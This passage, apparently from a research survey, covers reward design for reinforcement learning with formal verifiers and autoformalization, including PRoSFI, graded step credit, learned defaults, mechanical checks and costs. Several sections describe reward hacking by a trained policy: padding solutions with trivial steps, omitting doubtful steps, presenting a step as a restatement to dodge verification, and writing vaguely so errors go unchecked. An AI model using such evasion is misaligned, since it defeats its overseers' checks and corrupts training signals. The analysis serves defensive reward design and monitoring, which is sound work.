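The informal signal can be an answer key instead of a judge. PRoSFI, introduced in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, combines an answer key with a formal check of the reasoning. The policy writes a prose solution, then a structured list of steps. Each step gives a conclusion in formal logic, the earlier statements it depends on (fewer than five) and the rule that connects them. For example, from "everyone who has moral courage stands up for their principles" and "Hattie has moral courage", a step might conclude that Hattie stands up for her principles.

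A program turns each entry into a small statement for Lean or an automated solver, which has to find the proof. The policy only writes the claims. The reward depends on the whole response:

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, every step verified | 1.0 |
| Correct answer, some step not verified | 0.3 |
| Wrong answer in the required format | 0.1 |
| Anything else | 0.0 |

In this blend, the formal part is worth 0.7 and counts only if the answer is right. A missing verdict counts as 0, so a step that the solver cannot decide lowers the reward as much as an invalid one, and a policy gains nothing by replacing an invalid step with an undecidable one. If no formal statement can be extracted, the response gets 0 even if its answer is correct, which is less than a wrong answer in the right format gets.

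Under GRPO, the effect of this reward changes as the policy improves. If no attempt in a group earns 1.0, and five correct answers earn 0.3 each while three wrong ones earn 0.1 each, the advantages are +0.77 and −1.29, the same as a plain reward for correct answers would give. Once some attempts pass every check, a correct but unverified answer can get a negative advantage. In a group with two fully verified attempts, three correct but unverified ones and three wrong ones, the advantages are +1.68, −0.28 and −0.84. The policy can therefore learn to answer correctly before it has to write steps that pass.

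The experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 769 problems from ProverQA, a synthetic logic benchmark. One comparison arm gave a reward of 1.0 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a well-formatted wrong one, with no formal check. Another used PRoSFI's reward levels but required the policy to write complete Lean proofs. A response counts as sound if its answer is correct and its reasoning is valid.

| Training | Correct, hard split | Sound, hard split | Correct, extra split | Sound, extra split |
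|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 91.3% | 22.0% | 87.0% | 11.9% |
| Direct Lean proofs | 92.3% | 33.1% | 83.2% | 10.5% |
| PRoSFI | 93.0% | 76.1% | 91.9% | 56.1% |

The extra split contains 128 newly generated problems that are harder than the training set. On the hard split, about a quarter of the correct answers from answer-only training had valid reasoning, compared with about four fifths for PRoSFI. The answer-only policy often relied on common sense when the premises did not support a conclusion. In one case, it inferred that a motivated character had overcome a challenge, although the problem did not establish this.

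The published text and results table disagree about the direct-Lean arm. According to the text, both accuracy and soundness fell below the answer-only baseline. In the table, both fell only on the extra split and rose on the hard split, where soundness went from 22.0 to 33.1 percent. Either way, writing Lean directly was far less effective than PRoSFI. Only 13.8 percent of the arm's outputs on the hard split earned the full reward, so most of the reward came from the informal component, the answer key, without which most attempts would have earned nothing. This would explain why the arm's accuracy on that split stayed close to that of answer-only training.

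A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged soundness. The researchers checked 20 of its judgments by hand, ten for answer-only training and ten for PRoSFI. They agreed with all ten for answer-only training and found the judge slightly too strict on the ten for PRoSFI. The check therefore gives no sign of a bias toward PRoSFI, but it was small. Five of the ten PRoSFI outputs contained an invalid deduction, more than a soundness rate of 76 percent would suggest, though with so few outputs the difference could be due to chance or to harder problems in the sample.

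PRoSFI's policy also had to list its steps in a structured format, while the answer-only policy did not, so some of the gain in soundness could come from writing the steps out. Training a policy with the same format but no formal reward would show how much. PROOF-R1 offers cleaner evidence that formal rewards matter. It gives each step a formal score between 0 and 1, and removing these scores lowered the share of steps that the solver confirmed.

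PRoSFI also raised soundness on a second task, puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. On puzzles with eight islanders, one more than in any training puzzle, soundness rose from 47.9 to 80.9 percent. Accuracy was above 94 percent with either reward.

Accuracy on ProverQA depends heavily on the experimental setup. When Zhang and colleagues trained PRoSFI as a baseline for PROOF-R1, with the same 7-billion-parameter model, it answered at most 40 percent of the hard problems correctly. PRoSFI's developers reported higher accuracy, perhaps partly because they had removed every problem whose answer was "uncertain", which left only two possible answers.

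Formalization is also much easier in ProverQA than in most mathematics, because each problem supplies its premises in formal logic alongside the English. The policy starts with the right symbols and doesn't need any definitions that are missing from a library.

### Credit for each step

PRoSFI withholds 0.7 of the reward if even one step fails, which makes it sensitive to false rejections. In the earlier calculation from LeanSide's error rate, a correct eight-step solution had a 28 percent chance of having at least one step falsely rejected. Under graded credit, where each step earns an equal share of the formal reward, the same solution would keep 96 percent of that reward on average.

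*Logic-Verified GRPO* tests graded credit by checking each step separately with the solver Z3. It trains Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and evaluates it on the logic benchmarks FOLIO and ProntoQA. Accuracy rose by 8 to 10 percentage points both with graded credit and with a reward for the final answer alone. The two rewards gave different results on problems whose correct answer is "unknown" because the premises neither prove nor disprove the statement. The model recognized 41.7 percent of these problems before training, 55.6 percent after training with graded credit and 38.9 percent after training with the answer-only reward.

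This pattern is plausible, since a model that learns which steps are valid should detect when no valid derivation exists. But the sample may be very small. The three percentages correspond exactly to 15, 20 and 14 problems out of 36. If that was the sample size, graded credit and answer-only training differ by six problems.

A model can also exploit graded credit. If one of four steps fails, the solution earns three quarters of the formal reward. Adding four trivial restatements that the solver accepts raises this to seven eighths without fixing the error. Leaving out the doubtful step raises it to the full amount, unless another check detects the gap. PROOF-R1 partly addresses this problem by giving a valid step only 0.3 if it makes no real progress.

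The opposite approach treats every step after the first error as failed. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) does this for policies that write Lean proofs. If the third of eight steps fails, the solution keeps credit for two steps instead of seven. This suits a policy that writes Lean, because later commands depend on earlier ones and the policy made the error. In an autoformalization pipeline, a translation failure at the third step would also remove credit for the five steps after it, which may all be correct.

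It is also unclear whether a reward should combine many signals. *Rubric as Reward* scores logical reasoning on five criteria. Programs can check the answer, the validity of the steps and the format, but use of the premises and completeness require judgment. The study trained a 3-billion-parameter model with five different rewards and tested it on 166 hard problems. Rewarding the checkable criteria under separate weights gave the highest accuracy, 51.8 percent, which was 6.6 points (about 11 problems) above the untrained model.

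Training improved performance on the checkable criteria but worsened it on the judged ones, and models with nearly the same accuracy scored quite differently across the criteria. A blended reward can therefore rise because of its formal part while the quality measured by the informal part declines. Logging the two parts separately would show when this happens.

### Learning what a failed formalization is worth

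All of these designs fix the value of a missing verdict by hand. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, learn it from data. Their system divides a solution into steps, translates each step into a Lean statement and tries to prove it. Each step ends in one of four states:

- The step needs no verification, for example because it only repeats an earlier claim.
- Formalization failed.
- Formalization succeeded and the prover found a proof.
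- Formalization succeeded but the prover found no proof.

A small recurrent neural network reads the sequence of states and predicts whether the final answer is correct. The states are its only input, so it cannot distinguish a geometry problem from an algebra problem. It is trained on solutions with known answers, and about 2,000 solutions to 500 problems were enough. From these it learns how much, if at all, a failed formalization should lower its prediction, depending on how common such failures are in correct solutions.

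The states were weak evidence of whether a solution's final answer was correct. Of 43,652 steps from a Llama model, 30,809 became valid Lean statements, and the prover proved 25,017 of those. Of the proved steps, 56.7 percent came from solutions with a correct final answer, compared with 40.4 percent of the steps whose proof attempt failed. Neither figure is surprising, because a valid step can precede a mistake and the prover can fail to prove a true claim.

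Liu and colleagues then take a weighted product of the network's score and a process reward model's score, and use it to pick the best of five solutions. They chose a product because a very low score from either source should keep the combined score low, and it performed better than a weighted sum, the maximum or the minimum. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 for solutions from two of the four models they tested.

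| How the solution was chosen | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 50.5 | 39.3 |
| State sequence only | 55.1 | 48.2 |
| Best process reward model only | 58.1 | 49.7 |
| Best pair of two informal reward models | 59.6 | 50.1 |
| State sequence and process reward model | 60.0 | 52.4 |
| At least one of the five is right | 70.8 | 62.6 |

The state sequence did better than voting even though it contains no text from the solution. Adding it to a process reward model helped in both cases. For Llama, however, adding a second informal model helped nearly as much, and the difference of 0.4 points is two problems out of 500. The formal signal requires roughly four to eight times as many language-model calls as a process reward model. Liu and colleagues leave its use in reinforcement learning to future work, partly for this reason.

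A learned value is less reliable as a training reward, because it reflects the solutions the network was fitted on. A network fitted to the earlier Bayes example would score unchecked attempts at about 0.375, their probability of being correct. If training then makes the policy vaguer, so that 90 percent of its wrong attempts go unchecked instead of 50 percent, the true probability falls to 0.12/0.48, or 0.25, but the network still scores them at 0.375.

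Refitting the network on recent solutions would make its score for unchecked work accurate, but it would not remove the incentive to avoid being checked. As long as some correct attempts go unchecked, an accurate score for unchecked work stays above the score for refuted work, and GRPO can amplify even a small gap. The four states in *Safe* create another way to avoid checks. A language model decides whether a step needs verification, so a policy could learn to present a doubtful step as a restatement.

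Tao and colleagues trained a policy using only their fixed, learned reward model, on problems whose answers the rule-based checker could not confirm. The average reward rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps, but accuracy on MATH500 fell from about 75 percent at step 50 to below 20 percent at step 100, and to almost zero by step 150. When they used the same reward model on problems with easily checked answers, the kind on which such models usually train, accuracy settled at about 80 percent.

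## Making formalization failures rarer and detecting those that training causes

The default reward matters only for attempts that end without a verdict. A designer can make these attempts rarer before choosing a default, and can monitor whether training is producing more of them.

### Retries and selection

The simplest measure is to run the autoformalizer again. Suppose each try has a 50 percent chance of producing a faithful formalization and a 3 percent chance of producing an unfaithful one that passes the pipeline's checks. Eight independent tries raise the chance of getting at least one faithful formalization to 99.6 percent (1 − 0.5⁸), but they also raise the chance of accepting at least one unfaithful formalization to 21.6 percent (1 − 0.97⁸).

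The second figure matters most when the solution is wrong. A faithful statement of a wrong claim is false, so it has no proof. If the pipeline sends every accepted statement to the prover and stops at the first proof, it rewards the wrong solution whenever an unfaithful statement is provable. Each retry then adds another chance that a translation error will earn the policy a reward.

A selection step avoids this by choosing one statement before the prover runs. Faithful translations of the same text should be logically equivalent, while incorrect ones tend to differ from one another, so the pipeline can group equivalent statements and choose one from the largest group.

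| What goes to the prover | Chance that it includes a faithful statement | Chance that it includes an unfaithful one |
|---|---|---|
| The result of one try | 50% | 3% |
| The first accepted statement in up to eight tries | 94% | 5.6% |
| Every accepted statement from eight tries | 99.6% | 21.6% |
| One statement from the largest equivalent group in eight tries | 96% | 0.3% |

The last row requires a group of at least two and discards ties. It also assumes the worst case, in which all the unfaithful statements contain the same error.

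Real tries are not independent. In the *Magenta* study, 22 percent of the autoformalizer's statements passed both checks. At that rate, six independent tries would have covered about 77 percent of the problems, but the actual six covered only 68 percent. Errors can also cluster. If an autoformalizer usually declares a variable to be a natural number when it should be real, most of the eight statements will contain that error and the vote will select it.

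In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) compared several signals for selecting translations written for the solver Z3, where a program can test whether two translations are equivalent. They measured how often each signal scored a faithful translation above an unfaithful one that returned the expected verdict. The solver's verdict alone did no better than chance, at 0.5. Voting among five translations reached 0.863, and a 27-billion-parameter model trained to compare the problem with its translation reached 0.961. On a smaller test set, translating back into English and comparing the two texts reached only 0.578. Training such a model requires reference translations, which are scarcer in Lean.

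Soltani Moakhar and colleagues' system, Theo, chooses among candidate definitions partly by how many familiar facts its prover can derive from each. It also considers a judge's assessment of faithfulness and the length of the code, and generates more candidates if none is good enough. Provability is a safe criterion here because the facts are known to be true and do not come from the solution being tested.

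### Mechanical checks on accepted statements

Some unfaithful statements survive selection because language models overlook the error. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) adds two mechanical checks to review by language models. A numerical check evaluates the statement at sample points. A vacuity check replaces the conclusion of a proved theorem with an arbitrary placeholder and tests whether the proof still compiles. If it does, the assumptions probably contradict each other.

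In one case, the source listed the zeros of a function in order of absolute value, but the Lean statement assumed that their real parts increased. No list of all the zeros satisfies that assumption, so any conclusion follows from it. Lean accepted the proof, and every method except the vacuity check accepted the translation. That check might also catch the earlier translation that declared x to be a natural number with 3ˣ = 5.

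The table compares the full method with a single GPT-5.5 judge on three datasets.

| Dataset | Accepted statements that were wrong, judge alone | Same, full method | Correct statements flagged, judge alone | Same, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special functions | 15.7% | 4.8% | 17.6% | 45.1% |
| Graduate problems | 4.4% | 1.9% | 11.4% | 38.4% |
| Undergraduate problems | 14.8% | 9.2% | 8.0% | 14.7% |

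The full method accepted fewer errors but flagged many more statements that the dataset had labeled correct. On the graduate problems, experts found real defects in most of these flagged statements. The full method also adds a review by back-translation, so the mechanical checks do not account for all of the difference.

Mei and Douglas consider false alarms acceptable because auditing agents and people can review them. A training loop cannot send thousands of flags to experts, so each false alarm leaves a correctly translated attempt unchecked. Stricter checks therefore reduce false acceptances but make the default reward matter more. The numerical check also cannot evaluate most statements about limits or infinite sums, and it can miss a statement that covers a narrower range of cases than the original.

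### Negations and structured steps

Running the prover on a claim's negation as well turns some failed proof searches into refutations. How much this helps depends on the form of the claim. A single counterexample disproves a claim about all numbers, as x = 8 and y = 6 did for the wrong maximum of 1000. Disproving the claim that some integer solves an equation requires showing that none does, which can be much harder.

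A numerical search can find counterexamples with little compute before the prover runs. One of the graduate problems that Mei and Douglas tested stated that a single constant C bounds a certain error for every function of a given kind. The translation was faithful, and all the language-model judges accepted it, but the numerical check found a counterexample, f(z) = eᶻ. For this function, the statement requires |z| ≤ C|z|² for every small z, which no constant C satisfies as z approaches zero.

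A refutation can also show that a step is false without showing that the conclusion is false. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues found a computer-verified counterexample to a lemma in a published paper, but the theorem that relied on the lemma may still be true. A solution with a false step should lose credit for that step if the pipeline grades reasoning, but it might still deserve full reward if the pipeline grades only answers.

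Attempting to prove the negation increases the model's incentive to avoid the check. In the payoff model, avoiding the check gains dR − (1 − d)V, where d is the default reward and R and V are the chances of refutation and verification. Proving negations raises R. Take a solution with a 10 percent chance of being correct and a default reward of 0.3. If the pipeline verifies 80 percent of correct solutions and never refutes anything, avoiding the check loses 0.056 on average. If it also refutes half of the wrong solutions, avoiding the check gains 0.079. A designer who adds negations should therefore reconsider any default that rewards unchecked work more than refuted work.

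Another way to get more verdicts is to have the policy write its solution in structured steps, as PRoSFI does, so that a program can do most of the translation. This also makes failures easier to attribute, since if a premise is missing from a required field, the policy left it out. But some arguments may not fit a fixed format, and the format doesn't supply missing definitions.

### How far autoformalization has come

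AI agents can now formalize some of the longest proofs in mathematics. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Dozens of agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, with occasional direction from a researcher. In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reported that 1,000 agents had reproduced the result in 28.7 hours, using a third as many output tokens. Those agents started with 60 formal statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the first project.

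Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a larger project, formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of finite groups. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of Lean.

Gaps in the library are also shrinking. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* covers an algebraic geometry reference work of about 7,500 pages. Other projects can import its definitions and theorems, so an autoformalizer no longer has to invent them.

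Unlike a reward pipeline, these projects aim to prove theorems that mathematicians already accept, and their agents may change the argument to do so. Axiom's team had to resolve 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they took an alternative route around a problem in one published argument. Such a repair is right when the goal is a correct proof, but in a reward pipeline it would give the policy credit for an argument that doesn't work.

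The statement to prove was also fixed in the Fermat project, and a comparison tool confirmed that it matched Mathlib's version. A reward pipeline needs a new statement for each answer or step, and results on that task are weaker. *AIProver* compares a new system with 39 others on 771 theorems with written proofs, most of them from a library for the proof assistant Mizar. The new system combines a 119-billion-parameter open-weight model with software that manages its tools and retries. The table shows how often at least one of four attempts succeeded.

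| System | Lean accepted the code | Complete proof of the right theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 92.2% | 41.9% |
| AIProver alone | 94.8% | 36.7% |
| AIProver with Claude Code | 100% | 79.8% |

Language models judged whether the theorem was the right one, using the Mizar version as a reference where one existed. The success rates also give credit if any of the four attempts is right, whereas a reward pipeline has to identify which one is right. The researchers did not score whether the formal proofs followed the written ones, because they found no reliable way to check. On ShadowBench, another benchmark they cite, the best agent produced valid code for 61.8 percent of research-level statements, but only 11.2 percent matched the original meaning.

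Part of AIProver's improvement came from training the translator with a graded reward. Code that Lean rejects receives 0.05, a complete proof of the wrong theorem 0.30, and an incomplete proof of the right theorem 0.50, so stating the right theorem counts for more than finishing the proof. The reward requires a reference formalization for each training example, which a pipeline scoring new solutions does not have.

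### The cost in a training loop

The first Fermat proof took about 6 billion output tokens from an internal model comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, lists Fable 5.1 at $50 per million output tokens, so the output alone would cost about $300,000. At the $40 per million listed in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the output of the November run would cost about $80,000. The full bills could be much higher, since cached input made up about 95 percent of the cost at list prices in two of Theo's runs on research papers.

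A training loop formalizes shorter texts, but far more of them. *JURY-RL* trains on batches of 128 problems with eight attempts at each, which makes 1,024 attempts per step. The next table applies published costs per attempt to a batch of that size.

| System | Cost per attempt | One step, every attempt | One step, one answer per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIProver alone | $0.32 | $330 | $41 |
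| AIProver with Claude Code | $1.55 | $1,590 | $198 |
| Theo on competition problems | $29 | $29,700 | $3,710 |

Checking every attempt over 100 steps would cost about $33,000 with the cheapest system and $3 million with the most expensive. Theo's figure is based on list prices for metered access and covers only the proofs, because the benchmark supplied the formal statements. Theo's developers paid about $5 per problem through a flat-rate subscription, but such a subscription is unlikely to support a workload of this size.

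Time is also a constraint. Axiom reports that its prover took 110 minutes and 7 million tokens on one problem from the 2025 Putnam competition. If all 1,024 attempts used that many tokens, one training step would use about 7 billion. The attempts could run in parallel, but that requires a lot of hardware. When Martin's team ran about 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

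Designers will therefore probably use smaller translators and fewer tries during training than the headline projects did. The failure rate under those conditions is the one that matters for the default reward. Tan similarly cautions that headline results can overstate how reliable autoformalization is end to end.

### Would better translators make the default reward unimportant?

Better autoformalization could make the default reward for failed formalizations matter little, most plausibly for short answers to competition problems. *JURY-RL* already verifies nearly 90 percent of correct answers, and GPT-5.6-Sol found acceptable statements for every problem in the *Magenta* study. If nearly every attempt gets an accurate verdict, the default reward affects few attempts.

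But the default reward's effect shrinks more slowly than the number of failures, because GRPO gives rare outcomes large advantages. If seven attempts are refuted and one is unchecked, any default above the reward for refuted work gives the unchecked attempt an advantage of +2.65. If seven attempts are verified and a correct eighth fails to formalize, a default of zero gives the eighth an advantage of −2.65. If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of going unchecked, about 8 percent of groups of eight will contain at least one unchecked attempt.

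The remaining failures are also unlikely to be spread evenly. AIProver with Claude Code succeeded on 95 percent of the algebra theorems but only 71 percent of those in logic, set theory and related fields. As translators improve, developers will probably train on harder mathematics, where failures are still common.

A stronger translator could also replace failures with false acceptances, by guessing the meaning of vague steps or silently correcting invalid ones. Better translators would make the default reward for failures unimportant only if they also preserved the solution's errors, worked on every topic in the training set, and left the policy no way to cause failures. Current evidence doesn't show that translators meet these conditions in pipelines that check whole solutions, although it comes closer for those that check final answers.

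### Detecting failures that training causes

An induced failure is one that becomes more common because training has changed how the policy writes or which methods it uses. A designer can look for these failures by tracking the share of solutions that go unchecked on a fixed set of problems, counting type errors, rejected translations and failed proof searches separately. A rise in rejected translations would suggest that the policy is writing more vaguely. A rise in failed proof searches could mean the same, or that the policy is attempting more difficult arguments.

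Researchers have used parts of this check. *JURY-RL* reports the share of unverified majority answers during training, and *EasyPPO* tracked unfinished responses, which revealed a problem with masking. Using a fixed problem set and a breakdown by cause to find formalization failures induced by training has apparently only been proposed.

The total share of unchecked attempts can stay the same even as wrong attempts become harder to formalize. With the earlier failure rates of 20 percent for correct attempts and 50 percent for wrong ones, a policy that is right 60 percent of the time leaves 32 percent of its attempts unchecked. If the policy improves to 80 percent correct, that share should fall to 26 percent. But if wrong attempts also become vaguer and 80 percent of them now fail to formalize, it stays at 32 percent. Problems with known answers help the designer detect this change, because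 the failure rates for right and wrong answers can be tracked separately.

Comparing the trained policy's failure rate on each problem with the starting model's removes much of the effect of topic and difficulty. Whenever the designer tests the trained policy, they also rerun the starting model's saved solutions through the same version of the pipeline, with the same number of tries. A missing definition that blocks every solution to a problem then affects both models equally. This check for training-induced failures also appears to be untested. Eight attempts per problem give a noisy estimate, so the designer needs to average the differences over many problems. The check would miss vagueness that the starting model already had, and it could flag a legitimate change of method as evasion.

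Another model can restate an unchecked solution more explicitly, and the pipeline can then translate it again to test whether the wording caused the failure. If the restated version gets a verdict, the original wording probably contributed. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* shows that a second model can make solutions easier to verify, but it had a different purpose, and using restatement to detect failures caused by training is still a proposal.

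The restating model might fill a gap or correct an error, making a bad solution look like a good one with poor wording. The result is therefore more useful for diagnosis than as a reward. Extra tries can also recover some solutions without restatement, so a fair test would retranslate the original text the same number of times. It would also restate the starting model's unchecked solutions for comparison. If restatement recovers 10 percent of those but 40 percent of the trained policy's, the policy's writing has probably become harder to translate.

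Having experts grade a random sample of unchecked attempts is the most direct way to estimate how many are correct. *LeanSide* and *TinyV* used human grading in related settings, but neither followed a policy during training with an autoformalization reward. That would require experts to grade samples from several checkpoints.

Small samples can miss substantial changes. In the earlier example, the share of unchecked attempts that are correct falls from 37.5 to 25 percent when the policy learns to make most of its wrong solutions uncheckable. At the usual 5 percent significance level, comparing two samples of 100 attempts would detect this fall only about half the time, while comparing two samples of 250 would detect it about 86 percent of the time. The share could also fall because the translator has become better at handling correct work, so the grades need to be read alongside the failure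 rates.

Expert grading of unchecked attempts also misses vague solutions that the autoformalizer turned into provable statements, because those attempts count as verified. A designer would have to grade a sample of verified attempts to find these solutions.
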